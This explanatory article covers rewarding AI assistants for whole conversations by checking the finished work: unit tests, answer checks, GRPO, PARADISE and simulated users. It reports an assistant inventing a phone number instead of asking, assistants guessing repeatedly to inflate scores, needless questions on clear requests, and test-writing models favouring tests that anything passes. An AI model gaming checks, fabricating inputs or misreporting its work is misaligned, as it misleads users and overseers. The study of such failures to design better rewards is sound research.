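# Rewarding AI assistants for whole conversations by whether the finished work passes its checks

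## What it means to score a conversation by its result

Language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, now help people write software, solve problems and draft documents in long conversations. Developers can train a model for this work by scoring only the finished product. The model (the *assistant*) talks with a user until they have produced, for example, a program, an answer or a document (the *artifact*). A fixed procedure then scores the artifact, and the developer uses that one score to adjust the assistant. The method draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its past behaviour, and on the evaluation of spoken dialogue systems, a field that began working on the same problem in the 1990s.

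*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user asks for help with a Python function that splits a text file into separate words with the software library NLTK. The request specifies the function's name and its one input, the file's location, but not which of the library's word-splitters to use, how to handle errors, or whether to clean up the text first. Without *COLLABLLM*'s training, the assistant, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, replies at once with a complete function that also converts the text to lower case, strips the punctuation and discards stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The user, who asked for none of these steps, corrects them in later turns, but the final program is still wrong because its output lacks stopwords. With the training, the assistant first asks about the splitter, the error handling and the installation, then writes a program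 that passes every test, in a shorter conversation.

The *hidden goal* is the set of requirements that the user knows and the assistant must find out or guess. The user in this exchange was a *simulated user*, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini) that had the full problem statement and was told to behave like a person. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on similar coding tasks in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. They require the simulated user to answer the assistant's question without pasting in the specification or writing code.

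The tests are the *success check*. They are small programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for a document, it is an automatic grader. The *terminal reward* is the score used in training, which the assistant receives once, at the end of the conversation. A terminal reward that consists only of the success check is a *task-only reward*.

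Wu and colleagues chose a favourable case to print. The average pass rate over their whole coding test was 9.3 percent for the untrained assistant and 14.0 percent for the best trained version. The models are small by present standards, and training improved them but did not make them reliable.

### Scoring replies and scoring conversations

The older practice scores each reply on its own. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a conversation up to some point and rank several possible next replies from the assistant, and the developer trains the assistant towards replies that rank high. Nobody finds out how the conversation would have continued. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why assistants ask so few clarifying questions. On their account, the benefit of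 a question appears in the assistant's reply after the user answers it. Annotators never read that reply, so a complete answer that presumes too much looks better to them than a question.

The programming example fits the speculation. Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies, the guess and the questions, under several rules. A language model that graded helpfulness gave the guess the higher score. Applying the success check directly to the opening replies gave both zero, since the guessed program was wrong and the questions contained no program. The questions scored far higher than the guess only when the score included simulated later turns.

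Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy on factual questions that people interpret in different ways. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, the assistant then gave its final answer, and the clarifying question earned credit if that answer was the one the user had wanted. The researchers trained three models this way and measured how well their answers matched the full set of correct ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. When a reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies chose the questions, the scores were 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5. Scoring single replies is thus a poor way to identify useful questions. However, the comparison doesn't test the claim about annotators, because every training pair in it compared one question with another, never a question with an answer.

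Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues studied how preference training affects conversation in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). They gave models the opening turns of real human conversations (emotional support, language lessons and appeals for donations) and compared each model's next reply with what the human had said. The models' replies were 77.5 percent less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. They concluded that preference training widens this gap, though the detailed results are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, one model asked follow-up questions in 20.0 percent of replies before preference training and 16.0 percent after, while its clarifying questions, under 1 percent throughout, did not decline. These models date from 2023, but *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes language models as often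 settling on one plausible reading of an ambiguous request.

### The objective, and how training pursues it

The quantity that whole-conversation training tries to raise, in the notation of Zeng and colleagues, fits in one line:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau,z)\big]\quad\text{for conversations }\tau\text{ between }\pi_\theta\text{ and }U\text{ on tasks }(u_0,z)\text{ from }\mathcal{D}$$

Here $u_0$ is the user's opening request and $z$ is the hidden goal. Together they make up a task, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of tasks. The assistant is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. $U$ is the user's way of replying, and in training the user is simulated. $\tau$ is one complete conversation between the assistant and the user, and $R(\tau,z)$ is its terminal reward. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and over the many ways a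 conversation on each task might go. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this average, $J(\theta)$, as large as possible.

The hidden goal $z$ affects both the score and the user's replies, but the assistant can learn about it only from the opening request and those replies. Suppose that the request for a word-splitting function leaves two yes-or-no choices open and that users want each of the four combinations equally often. An assistant that guesses and stops will pass a quarter of the time. One that asks about both choices and uses the answers can pass every time, so asking raises its expected score even though the question itself receives no reward. An assistant that hands over a wrong program and waits for the user to correct it can also pass every time, and a task-only reward gives both the same score.

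To raise the average, developers commonly use *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as "comparing multiple answers to a single question"; in this setting each answer is a whole conversation. Zeng and colleagues run the assistant and the simulated user through the same task four times. The models choose their words partly at random, so the four conversations differ. GRPO takes each conversation's terminal reward, subtracts the average of the four, and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the relative scores are about +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2. Training then shifts $\theta$ so that the assistant's words in the best conversation become more likely and its words in the worst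 less likely. This step excludes the simulated user's words, since the assistant did not write them.

If all four conversations score the same, every relative score is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the comparison, whether the task was too easy or too hard. Every word the assistant wrote in a conversation also shares that conversation's relative score, so a good question in a failed conversation becomes less likely along with the mistakes that caused the failure.

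This procedure may not lead assistants to ask questions as reliably as the arithmetic suggests. *SpeakRL* (2025) calls it uncertain whether simple outcome-based rewards will do so consistently. When Zeng and colleagues applied plain GRPO to an assistant, with a reward made almost entirely of the success check, the share of unit tests its programs passed rose from 34.0 to 48.9 percent. But its conversations ended with the first program, before the user could comment on it. They also pushed an assistant with a more elaborate procedure to ask more often. In all six comparisons it asked more questions and its task score fell, by several points in mathematics and a fraction of a point in writing.

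Wu and colleagues' assistant did ask for clarification more often after training on coding conversations. In a separate question-answering test, it did so on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous items, up from 16.3 percent before training. It also questioned more requests that were already clear, and the share of unambiguous items it answered directly fell from 90.4 to 72.3 percent. The reward included a bonus for interactivity, which a language model graded, so the extra questions can't be attributed to the success check alone.

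### Success minus cost: PARADISE

The idea that success is only half of the score is much older than chat assistants. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems such as automated timetable services:

$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa)-\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The term $\kappa$ measures task success: how often the right departure city, destination and time got across, corrected for chance agreement. Each $c_i$ measures a drawback of the dialogue, such as the number of utterances or the number that went on repairing misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts $\kappa$ and the $c_i$ on a common scale. Designers set the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ by asking users how satisfied they were and computing the weights that best predict the answers.

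Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A confirms each detail in a separate question, while system B folds the confirmation into its next question. For the same journey, A takes 23 utterances and B takes 10. Over eight users each, A succeeds more often ($\kappa$ averages 0.83, against 0.66), but repairs take up 27 utterances per conversation, against about 10 for B. Satisfaction, which runs from 1 to 6 in this data, averages 2 for A and 3.5 for B. The fitted weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, which give A an overall score of −0.44 and B a score of +0.44, so A ranks lower despite succeeding more often. The difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the invented data are not evidence about real callers.

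PARADISE's success measure treats any correct train as equally good, whether local or express. Walker and colleagues point out this limitation, which many pass-or-fail checks share. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) adds that in later experiments the framework could not distinguish between different groups of users. Still, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes it as a widely used baseline, and its central point recurs in work on language models. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for each extra exchange, K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative overall score because it took too many turns. A task-only reward would miss this because it keeps only the success half of the PARADISE formula.

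### What a checkable result offers, and what it leaves open

Developers have practical reasons, including cost, for starting with the success check anyway. Wu, Galley and colleagues paid crowd workers $10 per conversation. The published settings of Zeng and colleagues imply nearly 30,000 simulated conversations for one coding run (208 updates, each on 36 tasks with four conversations per task). At $10 per conversation, that run would have cost about $300,000 in fees alone.

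A test suite is also repeatable, since the same program normally gets the same result each time. Simulated users are less consistent, and Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that one free to improvise will behave differently depending on which model plays it. Their benchmark, *UserSWE*, which has coding models fix bugs in conversation, therefore sets in advance which facts the simulated user may disclose and how it will speak at each turn.

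Developers probably value tests most for being hard to influence. A confident summary or an agreeable tone can sway a human rater, and language models that act as judges tend to overrate the output of their own model family. Neither affects whether a function returns the right value. *UserSWE* therefore uses test results as its primary evidence and a model's judgement only where the tests are inconclusive. Of the eleven systems tried on its 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the first turn, fixing 31.9 percent, while GPT-6 Astra had fixed 81.9 percent by the eighth turn. Tests can still mislead, because some reject a correct repair that differs from the original programmer's, and weak ones accept a repair that fixes nothing.

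Even a sound test checks only the finished program, so a pass leaves three questions open. One is who did the work. An assistant that chooses how to handle errors without asking, and happens to choose correctly, scores as well as one that lets the user decide. The first assistant's behavior is an example of *takeover*, in which an assistant does work or makes decisions that the user would otherwise have kept, without being asked. The training setup can even encourage takeover. Zeng and colleagues instruct the simulated user in mathematics to "Let the AI do the heavy lifting" and forbid the one in coding to write code, so no conversation in training gives the assistant a reason to leave part of the job to the user.

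Conversations can also differ in *user effort*, which is the reading, writing, answering questions and correcting mistakes that the user does to get the result. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, adapted PARADISE to present-day assistants and compared travel-planning sessions whose results had all earned the top quality rating. They measured effort in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and counted the assistant's tokens at half weight. The sessions ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens.

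The score also doesn't measure the user's *comprehension*, meaning their ability to say what the artifact contains, explain how it behaves and change it unaided. The word-splitting function passes the same tests whether the user can explain what happens to the stopwords or has never opened the file.

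## Setting up the exercise: the simplest case, a question with one correct answer

A question with one correct answer is the easiest task to score, but the designer still has to decide what the user knows that the assistant doesn't, what the simulated user may reveal, when the conversation ends, and which words count as the answer. A poor choice can raise the score without making the assistant better at working with a person.

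Suppose a user wants to know how many even divisors 360 has. It has 24 divisors, of which 6 are odd, so the answer is 18. If the user's first message states the whole question, the assistant can reply "18" at once and there is no need for further conversation.

### What to hide from the assistant

One way to give the conversation a purpose is to make the opening request vague. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from long, exact test questions and have a language model rewrite each one to keep at most one key detail, generalizing or dropping the rest while still hinting at what the user wants. On BrowseComp, a set of research questions that take extensive searching to answer, this cut the average question from 97.1 words to 17.8. One original describes a child who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018, gives the child's age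 each time, and asks what colour shirt the child wore at the last disappearance. The vague version asks only what colour shirt "they" were wearing when they went missing in 2018. The reference answer stays the same, and the simulated user keeps the original question, so it can supply the missing details.

In the divisor example, a good vague opening would be "Can you count the divisors of 360 that I need?", because something is clearly missing. "How many divisors does 360 have?" would be a bad one, because it is a complete question with a different answer, 24, and a sensible assistant has no reason to ask for more detail. Automatic rewriting can produce openings close to this. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, the original question is which company in Nepal employed a certain author as a biotechnologist, and the vague version is which company employed an author who had worked in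 Nepal. Many companies fit the vague version, but only one passes the check.

The hidden details also have to matter. A designer can test this by running the assistant on the exact and the vague requests, with no chance to ask questions, and comparing the scores. Sun and colleagues appear to have made this comparison, but their paper describes it in two ways. The introduction presents a rise from 44.11 to 64.50 as the gain from letting the assistant interact with a user who gives vague instructions. The results section presents a drop from 64.50 to 44.11 as the effect of vague prompts when there is no interaction. The results section is probably right, because their fully trained assistant scored only 56.26 when it worked from vague prompts and could question the user.

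The figures also come from a programming task, not from research questions. The assistant had to name the functions in a codebase that needed changing, and the score (F1) combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of the right functions it found. Hiding the details lowered the score by about 20 points, and the figures don't show that interaction recovered the whole loss. Letting an untrained assistant question the user did not improve the score. After training, the share of conversations in which the assistant asked at least one question rose from 51 to 85 percent on vague research questions and stayed low on exact ones.

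Zeng and colleagues hide no information of this kind in mathematics, where they use problems from the hardest level of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The opening request states each problem in full, so the only thing the user has that the assistant lacks is the reference answer. At every turn the assistant chooses between asking a question, drafting a solution and committing to its last draft. After training on mathematics it never chose to ask, whereas in writing, where the request leaves most of the document unspecified, questions made up 32.7 percent of its choices. Pushing the assistant to ask more did the most harm in mathematics, probably because asking used up a turn and there was almost nothing to find out.

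Wu and colleagues took 200 problems of the same level for their mathematics test, MATH-Chat, but the assistant learns each problem through the simulated user. Their printed instructions for the document task have the user begin with vague or incomplete demands and avoid copying out its private material. The mathematics version is presumably similar. This saves rewriting every question in advance, but the amount the simulated user holds back may vary between conversations. That matters when training compares several conversations on one task, as GRPO does, because the assistant gets credit for an easier start if one opening request happens to reveal more than another.

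### What the simulated user may reveal

A simulated user can tell the assistant more about the question ("I only want the even ones") or whether its answer is correct ("that's not right"), and the designer needs a rule for each.

Sun and colleagues limit the simulated user's information to the original question. The user answers from that question when it can, and otherwise may reply "I don't know". They also give their simulated users 20 different habits, 12 of which appear in training and 8 only in testing. One user responds only to multiple-choice questions, and another answers questions only at the beginning of the conversation. The assistant therefore gets the missing details only if it asks in time and in a form that the user accepts.

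The simulated user's verdicts on the assistant's answers are harder to control. In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics task, the simulated user sees the problem and the reference answer, but must never reveal or hint at that answer. When the assistant is wrong, the user expresses doubt and may say which step went wrong, without giving the correct value. When the assistant asks the user to confirm an assumption, the user replies "ok" or names the faulty claim in one sentence. Most people who bring a mathematics problem to an assistant don't have the answer, and could easily accept a wrong solution.

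Verdicts can reveal the answer even if the user never states it. If a question has four possible answers and the assistant may try four times, it can try each one and always succeed. An open-ended question with an answer such as 18 is safer, but the assistant can still try its most likely candidates in turn. A language model playing the user may also break the rule and state the answer. The designer can search the logs for conversations in which the reference answer appears in a user message before the assistant has given it.

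### When the conversation ends and which answer counts

The three exercises differ on every decision.

| | MATH-Chat (Wu and colleagues) | Mathematics task (Zeng and colleagues) | BrowseComp-Plus (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant lacks at the start | Whatever the simulated user leaves out of the problem | Only the reference answer | Most details of the question |
| What ends the conversation | The simulated user is satisfied or gives up | A correct boxed answer, or the limit of four visible replies | The assistant gives its answer |
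| What counts as the answer | The assistant's last answer | Any boxed answer in a visible reply | The assistant's answer |
| How the check compares it | A language-model judge | A test of equivalence to the reference | The benchmark's own answer judge |

In MATH-Chat, a *language-model judge* receives the conversation, the question and the reference answer. It finds the last answer the assistant gave and returns 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The judge can recognize "18", "eighteen" and "3 × 6" as the same number, but it can misread a conversation. In the same response, it also grades how interactive the assistant was, with instructions not to let correctness affect that grade.

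Zeng and colleagues require the assistant to put its answer in a box, a convention of mathematical typesetting, so that the check doesn't have to search the reply for it. A correct answer outside the box scores nothing, so the simulated user asks the assistant to box it. The user does this only when the answer is correct, so the assistant can infer from the request that it is right. The rule also accepts any reply that contains a correct boxed answer, so read literally, it would pass a reply that boxed both 18 and 24. Allowing only one box per reply would prevent this.

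Sun and colleagues label the BrowseComp-Plus score EM, the usual abbreviation for exact match, but it comes from the benchmark's official answer judge, and they don't describe it as a literal comparison of text. A literal comparison takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it would reject "navy blue" where the reference has "navy", or 0.5 where it has 1/2. In training, such errors lower the score and also make the model less likely to produce the words of a good conversation.

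With this many differences, scores from separate exercises are little help in judging which assistant is better. The untrained assistant in MATH-Chat solved 11.0 percent of its problems and the best trained version 16.5 percent, while the untrained assistant of Zeng and colleagues solved 69.14 percent of problems from the same level of the same collection. The underlying models, opening requests, stopping rules and checks all differ, and the scores don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

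None of the three checks measures who worked out the answer. Suppose that in one conversation the assistant explains the solution and gives 18. In another it asks what the user has tried, points out that the list includes odd divisors, and lets the user finish the count. Both conversations can earn full marks, but under the boxed-answer rule the second does so only if the assistant writes 18 in a box itself. If it just tells the user that 18 is correct, the conversation scores zero. The rule therefore gives the assistant some reason to do the last step itself rather than leave it to the user. A developer who wanted to train a tutor would need to score what the learner can do afterwards.

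### How repeated attempts inflate the score

Suppose that the simulated user objects to every wrong answer and the conversation stops at the first correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An assistant that is right half the time succeeds in 50 percent of conversations with one attempt, 75 percent with two and 87.5 percent with three. With the four visible replies that Zeng and colleagues allow, the figure would be 93.75 percent. The success rate rises even though the assistant is no better at mathematics or at understanding the user, who contributed only the word "no". Scoring only the last answer doesn't help, because the conversation stops at the first correct answer.

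Real attempts are not independent, so the true inflation is usually smaller. Zeng and colleagues' published averages give a rough estimate for their method, which also trains the assistant to predict the user's reply and revise its draft before showing it. Conversations averaged 1.78 visible replies from the assistant, and those that continued past the first reply averaged 2.24 further messages from the user, so about 35 percent of conversations continued. If no conversation stopped on a wrong first answer, about 65 percent of first answers were correct, and later answers added roughly 14 points to reach the final score of 79.62 percent.

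Those later answers corrected about two in five of the conversations that began with a wrong answer. Three more independent attempts, each with a 65 percent chance of being right, would have corrected 96 percent of them. An assistant that fails a problem once is evidently likely to fail it again. The averages don't show how many of the corrections used the user's comment on a faulty step and how many were just another guess.

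Extra attempts also complicate comparisons between training methods. The untrained assistant averaged 1.23 visible replies and solved 69.14 percent of the problems. Plain GRPO raised these figures to 2.16 replies and 74.08 percent. The extra attempts could account for some or all of that gain. They don't explain why the full method did better than plain GRPO, since it scored higher with fewer visible replies. The full method's private redrafting doesn't inflate the score in the same way, because at test time the assistant revises using its own prediction of the user's reply and receives no verdict until it shows the draft.

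The clearest sign of guessing in the logs is a final score that rises while the share of correct first answers stays flat and the number of answers per conversation grows. The assistant is also guessing if the user mostly objects without explaining and each new answer changes the number without using anything the user said. To measure how often guessing alone succeeds, a designer can draw several separate answers to the same question, with no conversation, and count a success if any of them is correct. If a conversation with the same number of attempts does no better, the user's messages didn't help.

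### Preventing guess-and-retry

The simplest remedy is to let the assistant submit only once and to give no verdict based on the reference answer before then. The user can still answer questions and comment on a draft, but only from what a person in that position would know. Zeng and colleagues come close to this in their coding task. The assistant shows provisional programs, and the simulated user compares them with its own specification but may not claim to have run them. Only the program the assistant finally submits is run on the unit tests.

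Another remedy is to reward later successes less. Zeng and colleagues subtract a penalty of at most 0.01 for the number and length of messages, while a correct answer earns 1. Each extra message from the user adds 0.00125 to the penalty, plus a little for its length. The penalty still has some effect because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. When all four conversations on a problem succeed, or all four fail, their rewards differ only by the penalty, so training favours the ones with the smallest penalty. The assistant therefore learns to avoid unnecessary turns on problems it can already solve. When some succeed and others fail, the penalty hardly matters, and the assistant still has a strong incentive to guess again.

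*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a much steeper discount. It trains assistants that carry out requests by calling software tools, and a success loses a fifth of its value with every further step. With this discount, the assistant that is right half the time and may try three times has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.64, or 0.78. An assistant that first asks a question and then always answers correctly earns slightly more, 0.8.

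Their other, more decisive rule ends the exercise with a reward of zero if the assistant attempts the task before it has the information it needs. Asking first still earns 0.8. The designer has to know which information is necessary, which is easy after deliberately deleting it from the request. The rule therefore suits vague prompts but is no use for a mathematics problem that the opening request states in full.

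Lu and colleagues also show why an assistant may need such a rule. When they removed a required value from requests to the model Qwen3-8B, the reasoning in 95 percent of its responses mentioned that the value was missing, but only 65 percent of the responses asked the user for it. In one case the model's reasoning concluded that it should ask for a phone number, but it then called the tool with a made-up number. Training on the outcome rewards alone raised the model's accuracy on a standard test of multi-turn tool use from 45.5 to 53.0 percent. But in a separate test where no tool was available, its rate of invented tool calls rose slightly, from 59.8 to 62.2 percent. Adding a second training signal, which scores each word of the assistant's reasoning and actions by how well it fits the available information, lowered that rate to 56.1 percent and raised accuracy to 55.2 percent. With the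 same training tasks, a simpler reward that marked a single step right or wrong produced a similar rate of invented calls, 55.6 percent, but lower accuracy, 51.9 percent.

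## Scoring code with unit tests

Two correct programs may have no lines in common, so developers score a program by running *unit tests*, each of which checks one piece of its behaviour.

Suppose a shop's software exports orders to a file, and every exported date is one day early because the program converts the time zone twice. Wu and colleagues use a similar bug as an example in *UserSWE*. One test could export an order placed on 3 March and check that the file shows 3 March. It fails on the faulty program and passes once the bug is fixed. Other tests check that the file contains every order and the right totals. They pass before the fix and should still pass afterwards.

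Let $b$ be the program before the repair and $g$ the maintainer's own repair, the *gold patch*. Each test $t$ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $b\oplus g$ is the program with the repair in place. The *fail-to-pass* set $F$ holds the tests that return 0 on $b$ and 1 on $b\oplus g$. The *pass-to-pass* set $P$ holds the tests that return 1 on both. A repair $\hat g$ written by the assistant solves the task if

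$$t(b\oplus\hat g)=1\quad\text{for every }t\in F\cup P$$

The training software takes the final code from the conversation, runs the tests on it in an isolated environment and converts the passes and failures into one number, the terminal reward.

### Three ways to turn test results into a reward

The reward can be the share of tests passed. Zeng and colleagues use this share in their coding task and subtract their small penalty for messages. *STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to train two models that cooperate without a user, one writing programs and the other writing tests. A stricter option gives the conversation 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

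*UserSWE* adds a discount for time. Its score is

$$\begin{cases}(K+1-k)/K & \text{if every test passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of turns allowed and $k$ the number used. A turn in which the assistant changes no code, such as a question, counts as half a turn. Wu and colleagues use the formula to rank finished assistants, but a developer could also train with it.

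Suppose the date bug comes with ten tests, five fail-to-pass and five pass-to-pass, and the assistant has five turns. The table gives the reward for four conversations under each rule. The figure in brackets is the relative score GRPO would compute from the four rewards.

| Conversation | Turns used ($k$) | Tests passed | Share of tests | All-or-nothing | *UserSWE* rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
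| Asks one question, then repairs the bug | 1.5 | 10 | 1.0 (+0.7) | 1 (+0.9) | 0.9 (+1.2) |
| Makes two wrong repairs, then a right one | 3 | 10 | 1.0 (+0.7) | 1 (+0.9) | 0.6 (+0.5) |
| Ends with a partial repair | 5 | 8 | 0.8 (−0.1) | 0 (−0.9) | 0 (−0.8) |
| Ends with the bug untouched | 5 | 5 | 0.5 (−1.4) | 0 (−0.9) | 0 (−0.8) |

Scoring by the share of tests passed gives 0.5 to a conversation that achieved nothing, because the five pass-to-pass tests passed from the start. A better method scores the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass, and gives zero if any pass-to-pass test breaks. The partial repair then earns 0.6 and the untouched program earns 0.

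Partial credit matters most when the assistant is weak. All-or-nothing scoring can't separate the two failed conversations, and if all four had failed, GRPO would have learned nothing from them. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on EvoCode-Bench v2, a set of 26 coding tasks in which 5 to 15 requests arrive one after another. Qwen3.5-27B passed 67.8 percent of the test cases, but it scored 6.3 under a strict rule that credits only the requests completed before the first failure. Four weaker models passed between 12 and 20 percent of the cases and scored zero under the strict rule. These scores come from evaluation, not from training with each rule, but a strict reward would presumably give the four weaker models little to learn from.

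Partial credit can also reward unusable work. An export that gets most dates right but fails at the end of each month can pass eight of ten tests, even though the shop can't use it. A common compromise is to begin training with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing scoring once the assistant solves some tasks completely.

Only the *UserSWE* rule gives different rewards to the conversation that began with a question and the one that began with two wrong repairs. Suppose the assistant's first repair is right with probability $p$, and the assistant learns everything it needs to succeed on the next attempt from either a question or a failed repair. The average reward is then $1-(1-p)/K$ for repairing at once and $1-1/(2K)$ for asking first. The rule therefore favors asking only when the first repair is more likely to be wrong than right ($p<1/2$), whatever the turn limit $K$. It also deducts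 the same $1/(2K)$ for a pointless question as for one that lets the user make a decision they care about.

The choice of rule changed the ranking of the assistants in *UserSWE*. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks within the full turn limit, came fourth on the discounted score with 0.561. Claude Opus 5 solved one task fewer but came first with 0.640 because it needed fewer turns. Of the 55 possible pairs of assistants, 17 differed significantly on the discounted score and only 5 on whether they solved the task.

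### Building a coding exercise with several turns

BigCodeBench-Chat, the coding exercise in *COLLABLLM*, is the simplest to build. Wu and colleagues took 600 problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks that require calls to software libraries, and gave each problem to the simulated user as its hidden goal. They use unit tests to score the code at the end of the conversation. The tests cover the full problem statement, so the assistant can fail because of a requirement that the user never mentioned and the assistant never asked about.

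*UserSWE* controls more closely what the user can say. Wu and colleagues built its 72 tasks from real bugs. They converted 50 from existing single-turn benchmarks. The other 22 come from the histories of software projects, and each has two linked bugs that the assistant has to fix in order. For every task they prepared a fixed set of facts: a clear and a vague description of the symptom, and a correct and a wrong idea about the cause. The set may not contain any name that appears only in the gold patch. After each turn, the tests run, and the simulated user answers the assistant's direct question if there was one. Otherwise it reports the most serious problem that a user could see.

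A separate behaviour model determines how the user describes the bug. The user may describe the symptom clearly or vaguely, and may offer no cause, the correct cause or a mistaken one. Some users drop a mistaken idea when the assistant argues against it, while others keep it until the assistant produces evidence from a test or from the code. Wu and colleagues measured how often each style occurs in real sessions with one company's coding assistant, using the 13,530 of 20,859 sessions in which the code changed. The user opened with a clear symptom and no cause in 53 percent of these, a vague symptom and no cause in 23 percent, and a clear symptom and the correct cause in 19 percent. Among sessions that lasted five turns on the same bug, the user stayed clear and correct throughout in 2.8 percent.

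Many simulated users behave like that rare person. When Wu and colleagues made the user clear and correct at every turn, three of the four assistants they tested scored higher, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 0.580 to 0.656. Kimi K3 fell from 0.470 to 0.428. An assistant trained only with ideal users may therefore be badly prepared for ordinary ones. However, the recorded sessions come from developers at one company, whose habits may not be typical.

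*Terminal-Universe* produces many more exercises. Wu and colleagues took recorded sessions of coding assistants, reconstructed the files the assistants had been working on, and had a language model invent new tasks for those files. Some tasks continue for up to six further rounds. Before each round, a model that plays the user updates a private list of requirements, and a second program writes tests for them before the assistant starts. The assistant never sees the tests or their error messages. If a test fails, the simulated user describes only the symptom ("the dates are still wrong in the export") and asks for a correction.

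These tests select training examples and are not used as a reinforcement-learning reward. Wu and colleagues kept 3,079 multi-round sessions and trained a model to imitate them. In 69.6 percent of these sessions, a round failed and the assistant later repaired the fault. Adding the sessions to 25,400 single-request examples raised the strict score on EvoCode-Bench v2 from 18.4 to 21.0. Similar sessions, made without test results to guide the simulated user, raised it only to 18.8. The benchmark is small, but the comparison suggests that the extra rounds helped mainly because the simulated user could see from the tests what was still wrong.

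### Tests that reject correct programs

The best evidence on faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model is given the original bug report and the code, and its fix is checked with hidden tests taken from the maintainer's own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of the 138, which is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower,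 because o3 solved those reliably.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the maintainer's code that the problem description did not mention. In one, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the maintainer chose, so a correct repair without a function of that name fails before any test can check what the program does. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not request. One description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three. Models often repaired the reported fault and failed the tests.

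OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the whole set), while five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent, which could be too low because nobody looked closely at the tasks the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set in which 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were judged unsolvable, so the figure depends on the judges and their standards.

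Such faults do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because GRPO then favours whichever conversation happened to match the maintainer's choices. In a conversation, the designer can also fix them by adding the missing detail to the hidden goal, so that the assistant can find it out by asking. This works for a requirement that a user would really have, such as the date format, but not for the name of an internal function, which someone reporting a bug rarely knows or cares about.

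*UserSWE* handles such cases by allowing a changed test. In one task, the original test called a battery-level function by the name used in the gold patch. The assistant had written a correct function under another name, so the judge proposed a test that found the function by its inputs and kept all 22 expected results. Wu and colleagues accept a changed test only if it passes on the assistant's program, fails on the unrepaired one and breaks nothing else. A model from a different family must also agree that the test still checks the required behaviour. They granted 51.2 percent of the requests for changed tests. Using this procedure in training would make the reward depend partly on a language model's judgement, which removes some of the reason for using tests.

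### Tests that accept incomplete programs

A suite can also be too lenient. For 9.4 percent of all tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", meaning tests that an incomplete repair can pass, as the main fault. The investigating agents chose it for 4.1 percent. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, probably because missing tests are hard to notice. Unlike an overly strict test, a missing test doesn't cause a failure that someone can investigate.

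Language models that write tests make the same mistake. In *UserSWE*, Wu and colleagues rejected requests that included 6 in which the changed test also passed on the unrepaired program, and 9 in which it no longer checked something the user had asked for. Together these make up about one request in eight. In *Terminal-Universe*, one model writes the tasks, the solutions and the tests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its tests may miss errors in its own solutions.

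Training a model to write tests doesn't remove the problem by itself. In *STRONGER-MAS*, Zhao and colleagues reward the test-writing model when a program known to be correct passes its tests. That reward alone favours tests that any program would pass. They add a second reward for the finished program's performance on a trusted set of tests, which gives the model some incentive to write useful ones.

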